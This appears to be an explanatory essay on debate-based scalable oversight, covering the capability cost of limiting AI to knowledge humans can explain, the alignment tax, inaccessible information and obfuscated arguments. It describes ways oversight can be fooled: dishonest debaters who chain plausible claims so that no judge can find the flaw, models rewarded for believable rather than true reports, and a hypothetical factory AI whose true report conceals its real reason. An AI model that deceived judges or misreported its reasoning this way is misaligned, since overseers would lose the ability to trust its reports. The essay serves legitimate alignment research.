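# Whether limiting AI to knowledge it can explain to humans is an acceptable capability cost

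## Debate, intent alignment and the origin of the question

Some methods for training advanced AI reward a system only for answers and plans that a human judge accepts after hearing the arguments. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, described how such a rule can limit what an AI does in an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released in October 2018. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can reject it because they do not understand it. If they reject it, they are, in Christiano's words, "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

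Approving a design without understanding it means judging the system by its results. Christiano compared this to a company whose owners train an AI to raise profits and take no interest in how it reaches its decisions. He saw serious safety concerns in that approach and preferred training in which people reward a decision because they understand why it is good. Applied strictly, however, that rule would exclude the accelerator design. Debate, the training method Christiano went on to describe, is meant to help people judge more such designs. It may not work for all of them, and researchers disagree about how much the remainder matters.

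### Intent alignment and scalable oversight

Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he saw alignment as the problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what people want them to do, an aim usually called intent alignment. An assistant that orders the wrong part because it misread a catalogue is still aligned in this sense, since it was trying to do what its owner wanted. It would be misaligned if it chose the part that earned the assistant's manufacturer the highest commission, because it would then be trying to do something else. A system can therefore lack a great deal of knowledge and still be aligned, so a limit on the knowledge it may use is not in itself a failure of alignment.

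Training needs a signal, and the signals that are easy to collect are poor stand-ins for what people want. Developers can train a system to maximise profit, website visits, or the number of users who press a button saying that the AI did well. Christiano feared a world in which machines make most decisions and pursue goals like these. People could provide a better signal by judging the system's proposals, but only as long as they can tell whether those proposals are good.

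Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) splits the problem into training a model to compute something people cannot, and checking that the trained model is computing it. The common approach is to use the growing abilities of AI systems to help humans supervise those same systems, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) includes this approach in its definition of scalable oversight. Scalable oversight may be needed well before any AI matches people in every field, since a system can be far ahead of them in one field and behind in most others.

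In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) rank tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are beyond the person's ability but easy to recognise when done well. Tasks are harder still to supervise when the answer looks fine but contains a flaw too subtle for the judge to spot. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and somebody would then have to point that out, and so on with no obvious end.

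Geoffrey Irving, the paper's lead author, recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that this regress had long seemed ridiculous to him. He had been imagining one module to explain an AI's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on. Before he thought of debate, he had also been worrying about amplification, an earlier scheme of Christiano's in which a human breaks a hard question into easier ones and hands them to copies of the AI. The decomposition might waste so much effort that the scheme could not compete with unsafe ways of building AI. Then DeepMind produced AlphaGo, a Go program whose training relied on search through possible lines of play. Irving saw that if each module had to find faults in the one before it, the stack became a two-player game, and machine learning was proving very good at those.

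### A debate about a holiday

In debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to some limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, but neither debater has to defend a falsehood, because both choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

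Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the two debaters, answers "Alaska". A judge who hears only this cannot know whether a better place exists. Bob, the other debater, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, and he would win if the exchange stopped there. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so Alaska now looks right. Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, so Bali is possible again. The exchange continues until one side sees no further statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns.

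The debaters never compare beaches or temperatures, and they never discuss Hawaii. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii at the third turn, Alice should have lost, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. Irving and colleagues picture the full case for a destination as a tree, with a branch for every point and every reply to it. The tree is far too big to show anyone, and a debate follows a single path down it. That path is informative because an opponent chose it. An opponent who wants to win attacks the weakest point in the other side's case, so the judge examines the part most likely to fail. The judge had not thought of the passport and did not know about expedited service, but could see why each mattered once a debater raised it.

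Debate depends on a good critic. If Bob has never heard of expedited passports, the judge settles on Alaska for a bad reason. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms. The judge's verdict provides the training signal. The winner receives a reward and the loser a penalty, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make winning moves more likely. One model can play both sides, which keeps them evenly matched. Because human time is expensive, another model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and replaces the human in most debates.

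After training, people can skip the debate and take the system's opening answer, on the theory that a system trained to defend its answers will open with one it can defend. Whether that answer is also true depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this claim as something to establish by experiment.

For the accelerator, the hope is that a critic attacks the design, the designer answers, and the disagreement narrows to something the judge can check. Christiano acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that this was hard to believe. He asked listeners to imagine a clever, well-practised judge who knows no calculus and has to decide between two quantum physicists arguing about the result of an experiment. By the end, the judge would still have no working grasp of quantum mechanics. Christiano could still imagine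 the procedure succeeding, but called it "an incredibly intimidating prospect".

### Where the limit on knowledge comes from

A developer could in principle start debate training with an untrained network, which would learn about the world only from verdicts on its claims. Barnes thought this inefficient. On AXRP, Barnes described an alternative in which developers take a language model that has already learned a great deal from text and train it to debate. Such a model starts with far more knowledge than any judge has, and the verdicts determine which parts of that knowledge are worth using.

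The holiday example can be extended to show what happens to knowledge that a model cannot justify to the judge. Suppose the model playing Alice has trained on millions of travellers' accounts and learned to predict, quite accurately, that people like this traveller come home from Bali disappointed. When Bob asks for the grounds, Alice can say only that the pattern has held up so far. The judge cannot read the accounts, and the model no longer has them in a form it could cite. Bob argues for Bali's beaches and wins. Training then makes Alice slightly less likely to mention the pattern or to choose Alaska because of it. Over thousands of debates, the model receives no reward for stating or relying on such predictions, however often they are right.

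Debate does not erase the knowledge. Irving and colleagues stress that it puts no restriction on how the debating systems are built, so the limit works entirely through what earns a reward. Alice might still use the pattern as a hint, favour Alaska because of it, and then look for another argument that the judge will accept. If there is one, the pattern has influenced her answer without appearing in the transcript. The limit therefore applies only when the pattern is the sole support for an answer. Irving acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that the arguments a debater gives may differ from whatever led it to its answer.

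In the same interview, Irving said that he did not expect "magic in decision making". If a very smart person had a better idea about how to decide something, that person should be able to explain it to him somehow. Yet he granted that debate as it stood had no room for a forecaster who has looked at all the past weather and simply feels that it will rain tomorrow, and that without a remedy debate "may not be competitive" with other machine learning. On AXRP, Barnes likewise said that debate is bad at extracting rules of thumb whose only support is that they worked on past data, but added that human intuition may be opaque partly because people were never rewarded for keeping track of their reasons. A model that wins by explaining itself might learn to reason in ways that are easier to explain. In that case, the same pressure that keeps some knowledge out of debate would make other knowledge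 explainable.

### The alignment tax

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. The entry of the same name on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, reality is probably somewhere in between.

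Christiano distinguishes between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. Individual developers could be persuaded to pay it, or whole groups of them could be brought to pay it together. To reduce it, researchers could speed up work on algorithms that are easier to align or make existing algorithms easier to align. He had drawn much the same contrast for 80,000 Hours, where he said that people can coordinate to resist the pressure to deploy whatever is most effective, or make enough technical progress that safety and effectiveness no longer conflict.

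Irving and colleagues wrote that, if all went well, systems trained by debate would be about as strong as systems trained with no safety measures. But they also considered that playing the debate game might take a larger model than just knowing the answer, which would make debate-trained systems weaker and developers less inclined to use them. They gave three reasons for optimism. First, training a system directly on answers often needs auxiliary machinery too, so the unsafe approach may require more resources than it appears to. Second, looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, and might make a system stronger. Third, people may not want answers that cannot be explained, since a system that gives them is less trustworthy. They added that waiting for debate to produce strong systems would still bring most of the benefits, provided that "the delay is acceptable".

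### Two opposed views

Opinion divides over that last reason. One view is that the loss does no harm to safety. An aligned system has to try to do what people want, and for that the judge needs whatever knowledge would change people's minds about a plan. If the accelerator design includes a feature that gives the AI control over the laboratory's power supply, the judge has to know about it. The judge doesn't need to know why one shape of magnet focuses the beam better than another. People who never learn this, or who do without the better magnet, miss out on some physics but keep all their control. Barnes came near this position on AXRP, saying that people could easily catch a model deceiving them if they could get it to tell them everything it knows, but that it was less clear they need everything. Still, Barnes called it a scary position to be in if a model held that much undisclosed knowledge.

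Opponents argue that those who accept the limit will lose influence to those who do not. A company or state that approves the inscrutable design gets the accelerator, which its rivals lack because they insisted on an explanation. If unexplained knowledge is valuable enough in enough fields, money and influence will gradually move to whoever is willing to act on it, and the systems that people can vouch for will matter less and less. On this view, even perfect alignment in a debate-trained system is no comfort, because such systems will not be the ones shaping events.

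The disagreement affects how long debate can serve as the basis of intent alignment. While AI systems know little that they could not explain, the two views lead to much the same recommendations. Those recommendations will differ more as systems grow stronger, if useful but unexplainable knowledge grows with them. Debate can stay in place throughout if giving up this knowledge only means that people forgo some benefits. But if giving it up puts developers at a competitive disadvantage, debate would stop being viable at about the time when oversight matters most. It would then need either a method of reaching the missing knowledge or an agreement among developers to go without it.

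In 2021 Barnes told AXRP that debate was mainly a convenient way to study amplification, which has basically the same limitations, and that developers would probably not train systems with it. They have since begun to do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way for a weaker judge to assign rewards to a stronger model's answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward and models can learn to exploit its mistakes. It leaves for future work the "fuzzy" tasks that have no automatic check, where, according to the paper, oversight should be most valuable. A limit to explainable knowledge would also be hardest to escape on these tasks, because only the judge's verdict supports an answer, whereas an automatic check can confirm a correct answer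 that nobody understands.

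## What "human-explainable" means, and what exactly is being limited

A rule that an AI may use only knowledge it can explain to people could mean several things. If an AI proposes a new magnet shape for a particle accelerator, the people in charge might insist on understanding why it focuses the beam better. They might instead accept a calculation confirming that it will, even if nobody understands why, or build a small test machine to check. Or they might accept only designs that use physics humans have already published. Each reading allows different designs, so how much capability the rule gives up depends on which one they adopt.

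These readings draw on four properties. Knowledge is explainable when a human, with AI help, can see why it holds. A claim is checkable when a weaker party can reliably tell whether it is true, even without understanding it. Advice has observable results when people can follow it and then see whether it worked. Knowledge has a human origin when the AI learned it from people. Debate rewards whatever persuades the judge. That is usually an explanation, but a sensible judge will also accept a good check or a long record of success, and need not care where the knowledge came from.

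### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano drew a related distinction based on what developers can train a model to report. Under his definition, one of the two ways information can be accessible is that developers can check it directly, using other accessible information if necessary. For example, if they want a model to predict what Alice will say, they can wait until she speaks, compare her words with the prediction, and correct the model. They only need to be able to run such a test once during training.

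The other mechanism is transfer. Sometimes the simplest model that supplies one piece of accessible information also supplies another that nobody checked. If the simplest way to predict tomorrow were an exact simulation of the physics, running it for longer would also predict next month. Christiano considered transfer unreliable, and did not know whether long-range predictions count as accessible. Accessible information is everything that can be obtained by applying the two mechanisms as often as necessary, and any other information the model has is inaccessible.

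He offered pairs of questions as likely examples. What Alice will say is accessible, but what she is thinking is not. Developers can find out whether a machine will break down tomorrow, but perhaps not whether one of its parts has hard-to-observe damage. They can also find out whether an argument is convincing, but not always whether it is correct. This last distinction is central to debate, because a judge's verdict directly measures only whether the argument convinced the judge.

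A model may well need the inaccessible half of a pair to predict the other half. To predict Alice's words, for example, it probably keeps track of her mood. Suppose developers ask whether Alice is happy and reward believable, consistent answers. A model could earn the reward by translating its internal picture of Alice into words, or by working out which answer the developers would find most believable. The second policy may be easier to learn because it needs no translation. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that correctly predicts that Bob will refuse ice cream. Bob refuses it every third day, but "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more sensible, so trainers who can check neither explanation may reward the false one.

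Information can therefore be inaccessible even when people can understand it. Anyone can understand the sentence "Alice is unhappy", but the developers have no test that separates a true report of her mood from a plausible but false one. Conversely, a good test can make an answer accessible even if nobody can understand the grounds for it. Christiano worried about inaccessible information mainly because people who cannot use it might lose out to AI systems that can. His worry covers both unexplained physics and plain facts that nobody can get a model to report honestly.

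### Proofs that a computer checked first

Mathematics in 2026 has produced many answers that people can trust but cannot yet explain. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can confirm every step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none of them with Lean code, over a sign error.

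A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified the statement and the proof within a day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Alpöge admitted that he presented the complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

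Somebody who needs only the truth of the hypothesis, perhaps because another theorem depends on it, can use it now. Somebody who hoped to learn new mathematics from the proof has to wait until people have worked through it. A rule requiring only a check would have admitted the theorem within a day, but one requiring an explanation would still exclude it. For some theorems, the explanation might never come. *The Leiden Declaration*, an essay on a statement of mathematicians' values, raises the possibility of a true conjecture whose shortest proof is 10 billion lines long. If nobody could summarise such a proof, requiring an explanation would impose a capability ceiling, meaning a loss that no amount of computing or money could make up for.

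People who use Lean still have to understand the claim itself. The Xena blog shows how easily a claim can go wrong with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that, for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any power *n* of at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. An expert can spot this error in two lines of code, but the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in October 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had yet to meet anyone who had carefully checked the hardest of them.

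The code may also prove less than the paper does. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result. One of those papers settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. People can also disagree about what a correctly stated theorem achieves. OpenAI described its result on Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, as including part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a polemical blog post, objects that the official description of the problem excludes the weak form of existence that OpenAI proved. The kernel cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what the prize problem requires.

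A computer-checked result can come with an explanation of a different argument, so readers may understand the explanation without understanding the argument that the computer checked. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

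These complications take far less work than writing the proofs out by hand used to. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would need about 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper into checkable form, while OpenAI needed 17. The legibility tax is the part of the alignment tax that comes from making outputs easy for a weaker party to check. In mathematics, it has therefore fallen by a factor of several thousand. It has not fallen in the same way in other fields, because nobody can write a claim like "this traveller will enjoy Alaska" as a theorem.

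### Human origins and expert hunches

DeepMind trained its original Go program, AlphaGo, partly on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without those records by playing against itself, and it beat the original. Neither program had to justify its moves to anyone, so the result is evidence about the capability lost by relying on human-derived knowledge, not by requiring explanations. An AI debater could also learn from self-play and then argue for its moves, and people may be able to learn some of what such a program discovers.

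Knowledge can also be new to people even when it consists almost entirely of things they had already written down. Scientific American reports that the key step in one new theorem by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from two human papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Progress depended on patiently combining existing human ideas, and specialists could follow the argument, so requiring an explanation would not have limited the model here.

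Experts' hunches are harder to classify. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is about to get worse before any measurement has changed. Christiano gave the example of a person who feels that some code will be hard to maintain but can say little in support except that such feelings have been right before. Both hunches are learned rules of thumb that rest only on past success, but the doctor's can be tested sooner. A hospital can log the doctor's predictions and count within days how many came true. The programmer's prediction may take years to test, and by then the team will have changed the code for other reasons.

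Such a log lets a judge rely on a claim that people can understand and check, such as "This doctor was right in 90 of the last 100 cases", even if the reason for worrying about this particular patient stays hidden. In the holiday debate, Alice's pattern would have been more convincing if she could have shown a list of forecasts, each made before the trip, and their outcomes. But a record supports a hunch only if the new case resembles the old ones, which can be hard to judge without knowing what the hunch is based on. The acceptable error rate also depends on the stakes. Ten false alarms in a hundred are tolerable if they lead to some extra blood tests, but ten bad accelerator designs in a hundred could be ruinous.

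People also have to be able to see the results that matter. Another of Christiano's pairs contrasts the figure on a financial statement with the money its owner really has. If people judge an AI by the statement, it could raise the figure while running up debts that don't appear there. But if people can see the real consequences, they may not need to understand the mechanism. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a case in which Alice is ill because of exotic nanobots, for which people have no concept, so the AI might be unable to express the cause in human terms. According to the post, Christiano thinks this may not matter for alignment as long as the AI remains competitive and people can access the effects on Alice. They could then tell the AI to prevent the illness without understanding its cause.

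### Accepting an answer without seeing the reasoning

The Lean kernel checks every step of a proof, but a person usually has time to check only a few. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examines when a few are enough. The paper calls it "verifiability without transparency" when a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or the support offered for it, without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it reached the answer. This approach comes from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

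In the main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before asking the AI anything, the organiser lists every requirement, for example that sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. The organiser then draws requirements at random and checks the relevant entries against fixed records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the claim is false whatever the AI says. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule has at least one conflict, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing a conflict.

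The evidence for a claim starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by *p*, an upper bound on the probability that a false claim passes the check. If *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly, then *p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, and accepts it once the evidence reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the evidence has to reach 20.

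This works because the evidence for a false claim does not grow on average. It is multiplied by 1/*p* with probability at most *p*, and otherwise falls to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far.

Before the review, the person has to make sure several conditions hold. The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay the same throughout. The values of *q* and *c* need a justification that does not rely on the AI's honesty. The person also needs enough time and concentration to complete enough rounds. Even a true claim can fail, because in any round the AI may give a poor answer or the person may make a mistake. More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but give a true claim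 more chances to fail.

The method can be useless or take very little work, depending on how many checks it needs. If a schedule has 100 requirements and one conflict, and the organiser never makes a mistake, the evidence reaches 20 only after 299 passed draws, whereas reading the whole list would take 100 comparisons. Random checks save work when any error in the answer shows up in a large share of them. One example is checking the claim that multiplying two large grids of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third grid, *C*. A person can choose a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times the same column. This takes much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* fails at least half the time. A wrong *C* therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks.

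Zhang and colleagues calculated how the two approaches would compare given the same amount of human effort, using assumed rates of human error and no human participants. Five short checks kept the risk of accepting a wrong product to about 3.3%. One full multiplication would be exact if nobody made a mistake, but mistakes are more likely in a longer calculation, so it could only guarantee a risk of at most 6.2%. The paper also reports simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult exam questions. Answers that were unchanged after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. Free questioning has no known *q*, so passing it does not carry the same guarantee.

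The holiday recommendation fails the conditions. There is no complete list of requirements for "Alaska is the best choice", and no random question has a known chance of exposing bad advice. Debate can still be used to examine the recommendation, but nobody can quantify the chance that the opposing debater finds the flaw.

### What the AI says, what training rewards and what the AI acts upon

After deciding what counts as an acceptable reason, people must also decide where to require one. They can restrict what the AI says, so that it states only conclusions it can support. They can restrict what training rewards, as debate does. Or they can restrict what the AI acts on, so that none of its decisions depends on knowledge it cannot support.

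An AI can obey a restriction on what it says and still act on knowledge it hasn't explained, as Alice does when she uses her pattern as a hint. Suppose an AI plans maintenance in a factory where 40 pumps are due for service this month. From years of sensor readings, it has learned a heuristic that identifies pump 7 as likely to fail. It sends the engineers to pump 7 first and reports that the pump is due under the manufacturer's schedule. The report is true and anyone can check it, but the schedule would have justified a visit to any of the 40 pumps. The AI chose pump 7 because of the heuristic, which it did not explain.

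The effect of a restriction on rewards depends on what else the factory rewards. A judge who scores only the argument would give pump 7 and pump 8 the same mark, so training would neither encourage the heuristic nor remove it. If the factory also rewarded the AI for reducing breakdowns, training would strengthen the heuristic, but the reports would still be impeccable and would not reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had biased their answers. To enforce a restriction on action, the engineers would need to find out what the choice depended on, for instance by disabling the heuristic and seeing whether the AI still picked pump 7.

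A restriction on action can also leave the AI free to speak. The system could tell the engineers that it expects pump 7 to fail but cannot say why, and then follow the ordinary schedule. But if the engineers visit pump 7 because of that warning, the factory is still using unexplained knowledge, even though people are the ones acting on it.

Both sides of the dispute over the capability cost care about whether an AI uses knowledge it can't explain, regardless of what it says about that knowledge. A trading firm, for example, profits from a pattern by trading on it and loses nothing by keeping it secret.

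How much the AI gives up depends on how strictly people apply the restriction. Under a lenient version, every action needs a justification that people can follow, and the AI may use its heuristics to choose among the justified actions. The factory keeps most of the benefit of the sensor data, but its managers must accept any choice the schedule permits, because they don't know how the AI chooses. Under a strict version, heuristics may not influence the choice at all. The AI would have to take the pumps in scheduled order, and if pump 7 came last, it might break down before its turn even though the AI had predicted the failure.

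## What debate can and cannot bring out of a model

The factory AI could keep quiet about why it chose pump 7 because nobody made it argue for the choice. Debate would require it to argue. How much knowledge people give up by relying on debate depends on how much of what a model knows it can defend to a weaker judge. In theory, it can defend a great deal. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate could let a judge settle questions far too large for the judge to work through, provided that both debaters play perfectly. Real debaters don't, and Beth Barnes has described two kinds of knowledge that may be lost as a result: conclusions whose supporting arguments are too long to search for mistakes, and heuristics that rest on more data than anyone can show a judge.

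### How one path can settle a large question

The proof comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long the solution takes to find. Sudoku is an example, since a very large grid can take a long time to fill in but is quick to check. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however much time it needs. One of these is working out which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The computer can try every possible continuation and reuse the same memory each time,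 but this could take billions of years.

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which problems each kind of supervision can handle. A judge who answers alone can handle only problems in P, while one who checks a solution proposed by an AI can handle problems in NP. In a debate with perfect play, the first debater wins only by making a statement that survives every reply the opponent could give. Each further exchange lets the judge handle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

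For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes between 1 and 16, when there are 6. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test all sixteen. Alice must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob must say which half is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
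| 9–16 | 3 primes | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 primes | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 prime | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Because her total was false, her count for at least one half had to be false too, and the same held at each further split until the error came down to a single number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a thousand rounds would cover every number of up to a thousand binary digits, which is far more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe. If Alice had answered 6, she could have given correct counts at every split, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

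This works only if Bob chooses the right half every time. He therefore has to know how many primes each half contains, and for very large ranges even the fastest counting method known in 2018 would have taken far too long. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

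They also make less demanding assumptions. The judge has to decide the final claim correctly, and training has to find something close to perfect play. Whatever the debaters show the judge must be genuine, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. The halving method can also settle the outcome of a long simulation, such as a model of the weather, but only if the simulation involves no chance, because otherwise there is no single correct halfway state for Alice to report.

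### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what went wrong when people played the debaters and tried to win by any means the rules allowed. Better rules could fix some of the problems. In a question about melting icebergs, for instance, a dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice in one step, and the ice plus an air bubble inside it in another. Their remedy, intended for AI debaters, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy is saved before it is clear which meaning will help, so it has to commit to one or risk a contradiction. This rule, called cross-examination, extends the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose supporting arguments are exponentially long.

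Another rule helps a judge who cannot tell which claim to examine. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can only guess where to look. Barnes and Christiano let the debaters decide, but deduct a small part of their score each time they do. A debater who knows where the mistake is will recover those points by exposing it, so only a debater who is bluffing will keep losing points.

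This rule relies on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can locate the error. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and argues that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Splitting the range further poses the same problem. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

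Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. They worry more about ordinary subjects, and they describe how a dishonest debater could obfuscate those. The debater picks a reasonable-sounding claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also be substantial enough to help the debater's case if the judge accepts it when it is false. The debater then defends that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on many times. By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything, and it doesn't know which of its assumptions are false.

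Suppose a judge must assess two arguments of 1,000 steps each, one sound and the other with a single fatal error that neither debater can find. If the judge checks 20 steps of each at random, the sound argument passes, but so does the flawed one 98% of the time. Accepting such arguments will often reward falsehoods, but rejecting them means giving up every true conclusion that needs an argument of this kind, including some that both debaters know to be true.

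A judge's experience with a subject may help them spot an obfuscated argument. Barnes told AXRP that a long argument about forces in a mechanics problem might look suspicious, because arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Barnes also admitted that the evidence for the obfuscated arguments problem was thin. The team had written and reviewed a number of these arguments and concluded that a practised debater could produce more, but had not demonstrated this in a way that should convince others.

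If the problem is as general as Barnes and Christiano suspect, debate loses much of the gain implied by the 2018 theorem. They conclude that when debaters can solve only problems in P, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). In this class, a prover supplies a written proof and a verifier checks it in polynomial time, using some randomness. This means someone must be able to write out the whole argument at a length that a checker can manage. Debate could still help with arguments that are too long for an unaided human but short compared with the computation used in training.

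Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions lack an argument this short. Experts can justifiably feel 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can show a layperson why in an argument whose every step can be checked. They rely heavily on concepts that they may trust because of long experience. The same happens with AI. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of a computation that people could judge can be too long for the AI to produce, even when a version that another AI could judge is quite short.

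### Knowledge that rests on a training history

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step and learning from data. Obfuscated arguments limit what debate can do with step-by-step reasoning. Knowledge learned from data poses a more basic problem, because there may be no argument to check for flaws.

On AXRP, Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem by considering energy or forces. Suppose a bead starts from rest and slides without friction down a curved wire, dropping 5 metres. Alice equates the potential energy the bead loses with the kinetic energy it gains, and gets a final speed of √(2 × 9.8 × 5), or about 9.9 metres per second, whatever the shape of the wire. Bob works out the force on the bead at every point of the wire, adds up the effects and gets 8 metres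 per second. The two methods agree when applied correctly, so somebody has made a mistake. The judge can find it in a problem this simple, but in a much harder one, where both calculations are too long to check, it would help to know which method goes wrong less often. Alice says energy arguments have worked better on the problems she has seen, and Bob says force arguments have worked better on the ones he has seen.

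In principle they could settle this in the same way as the number of primes. Alice would state how often the energy method succeeded in each half of her training problems, Bob would dispute one of the figures, and they would continue until they reached a single problem that the judge could check. But Alice doesn't know the figures because, as with her holiday pattern, she no longer has the cases behind her habit. Bob doesn't have his either. To debate this properly, they would have to go through all the training data again every time a debate depended on a heuristic.

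If the developers had kept the old problems, the judge could avoid most of this work by trying both methods on a random sample of them. But as with the doctor's log, a good record would help only if the new problem resembled the old ones. A heuristic learned because it fitted the training data will do well on that data, even if it fitted for the wrong reason.

### Imitative generalisation

Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* illustrates that danger with photographs of dogs. Suppose a network learns to recognise breeds from labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. It might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photograph with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly, but the second fails when a husky stands on grass. Somebody who had never heard of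 huskies would still find the first rule more believable, because a breed's name normally refers to the dog, not the ground.

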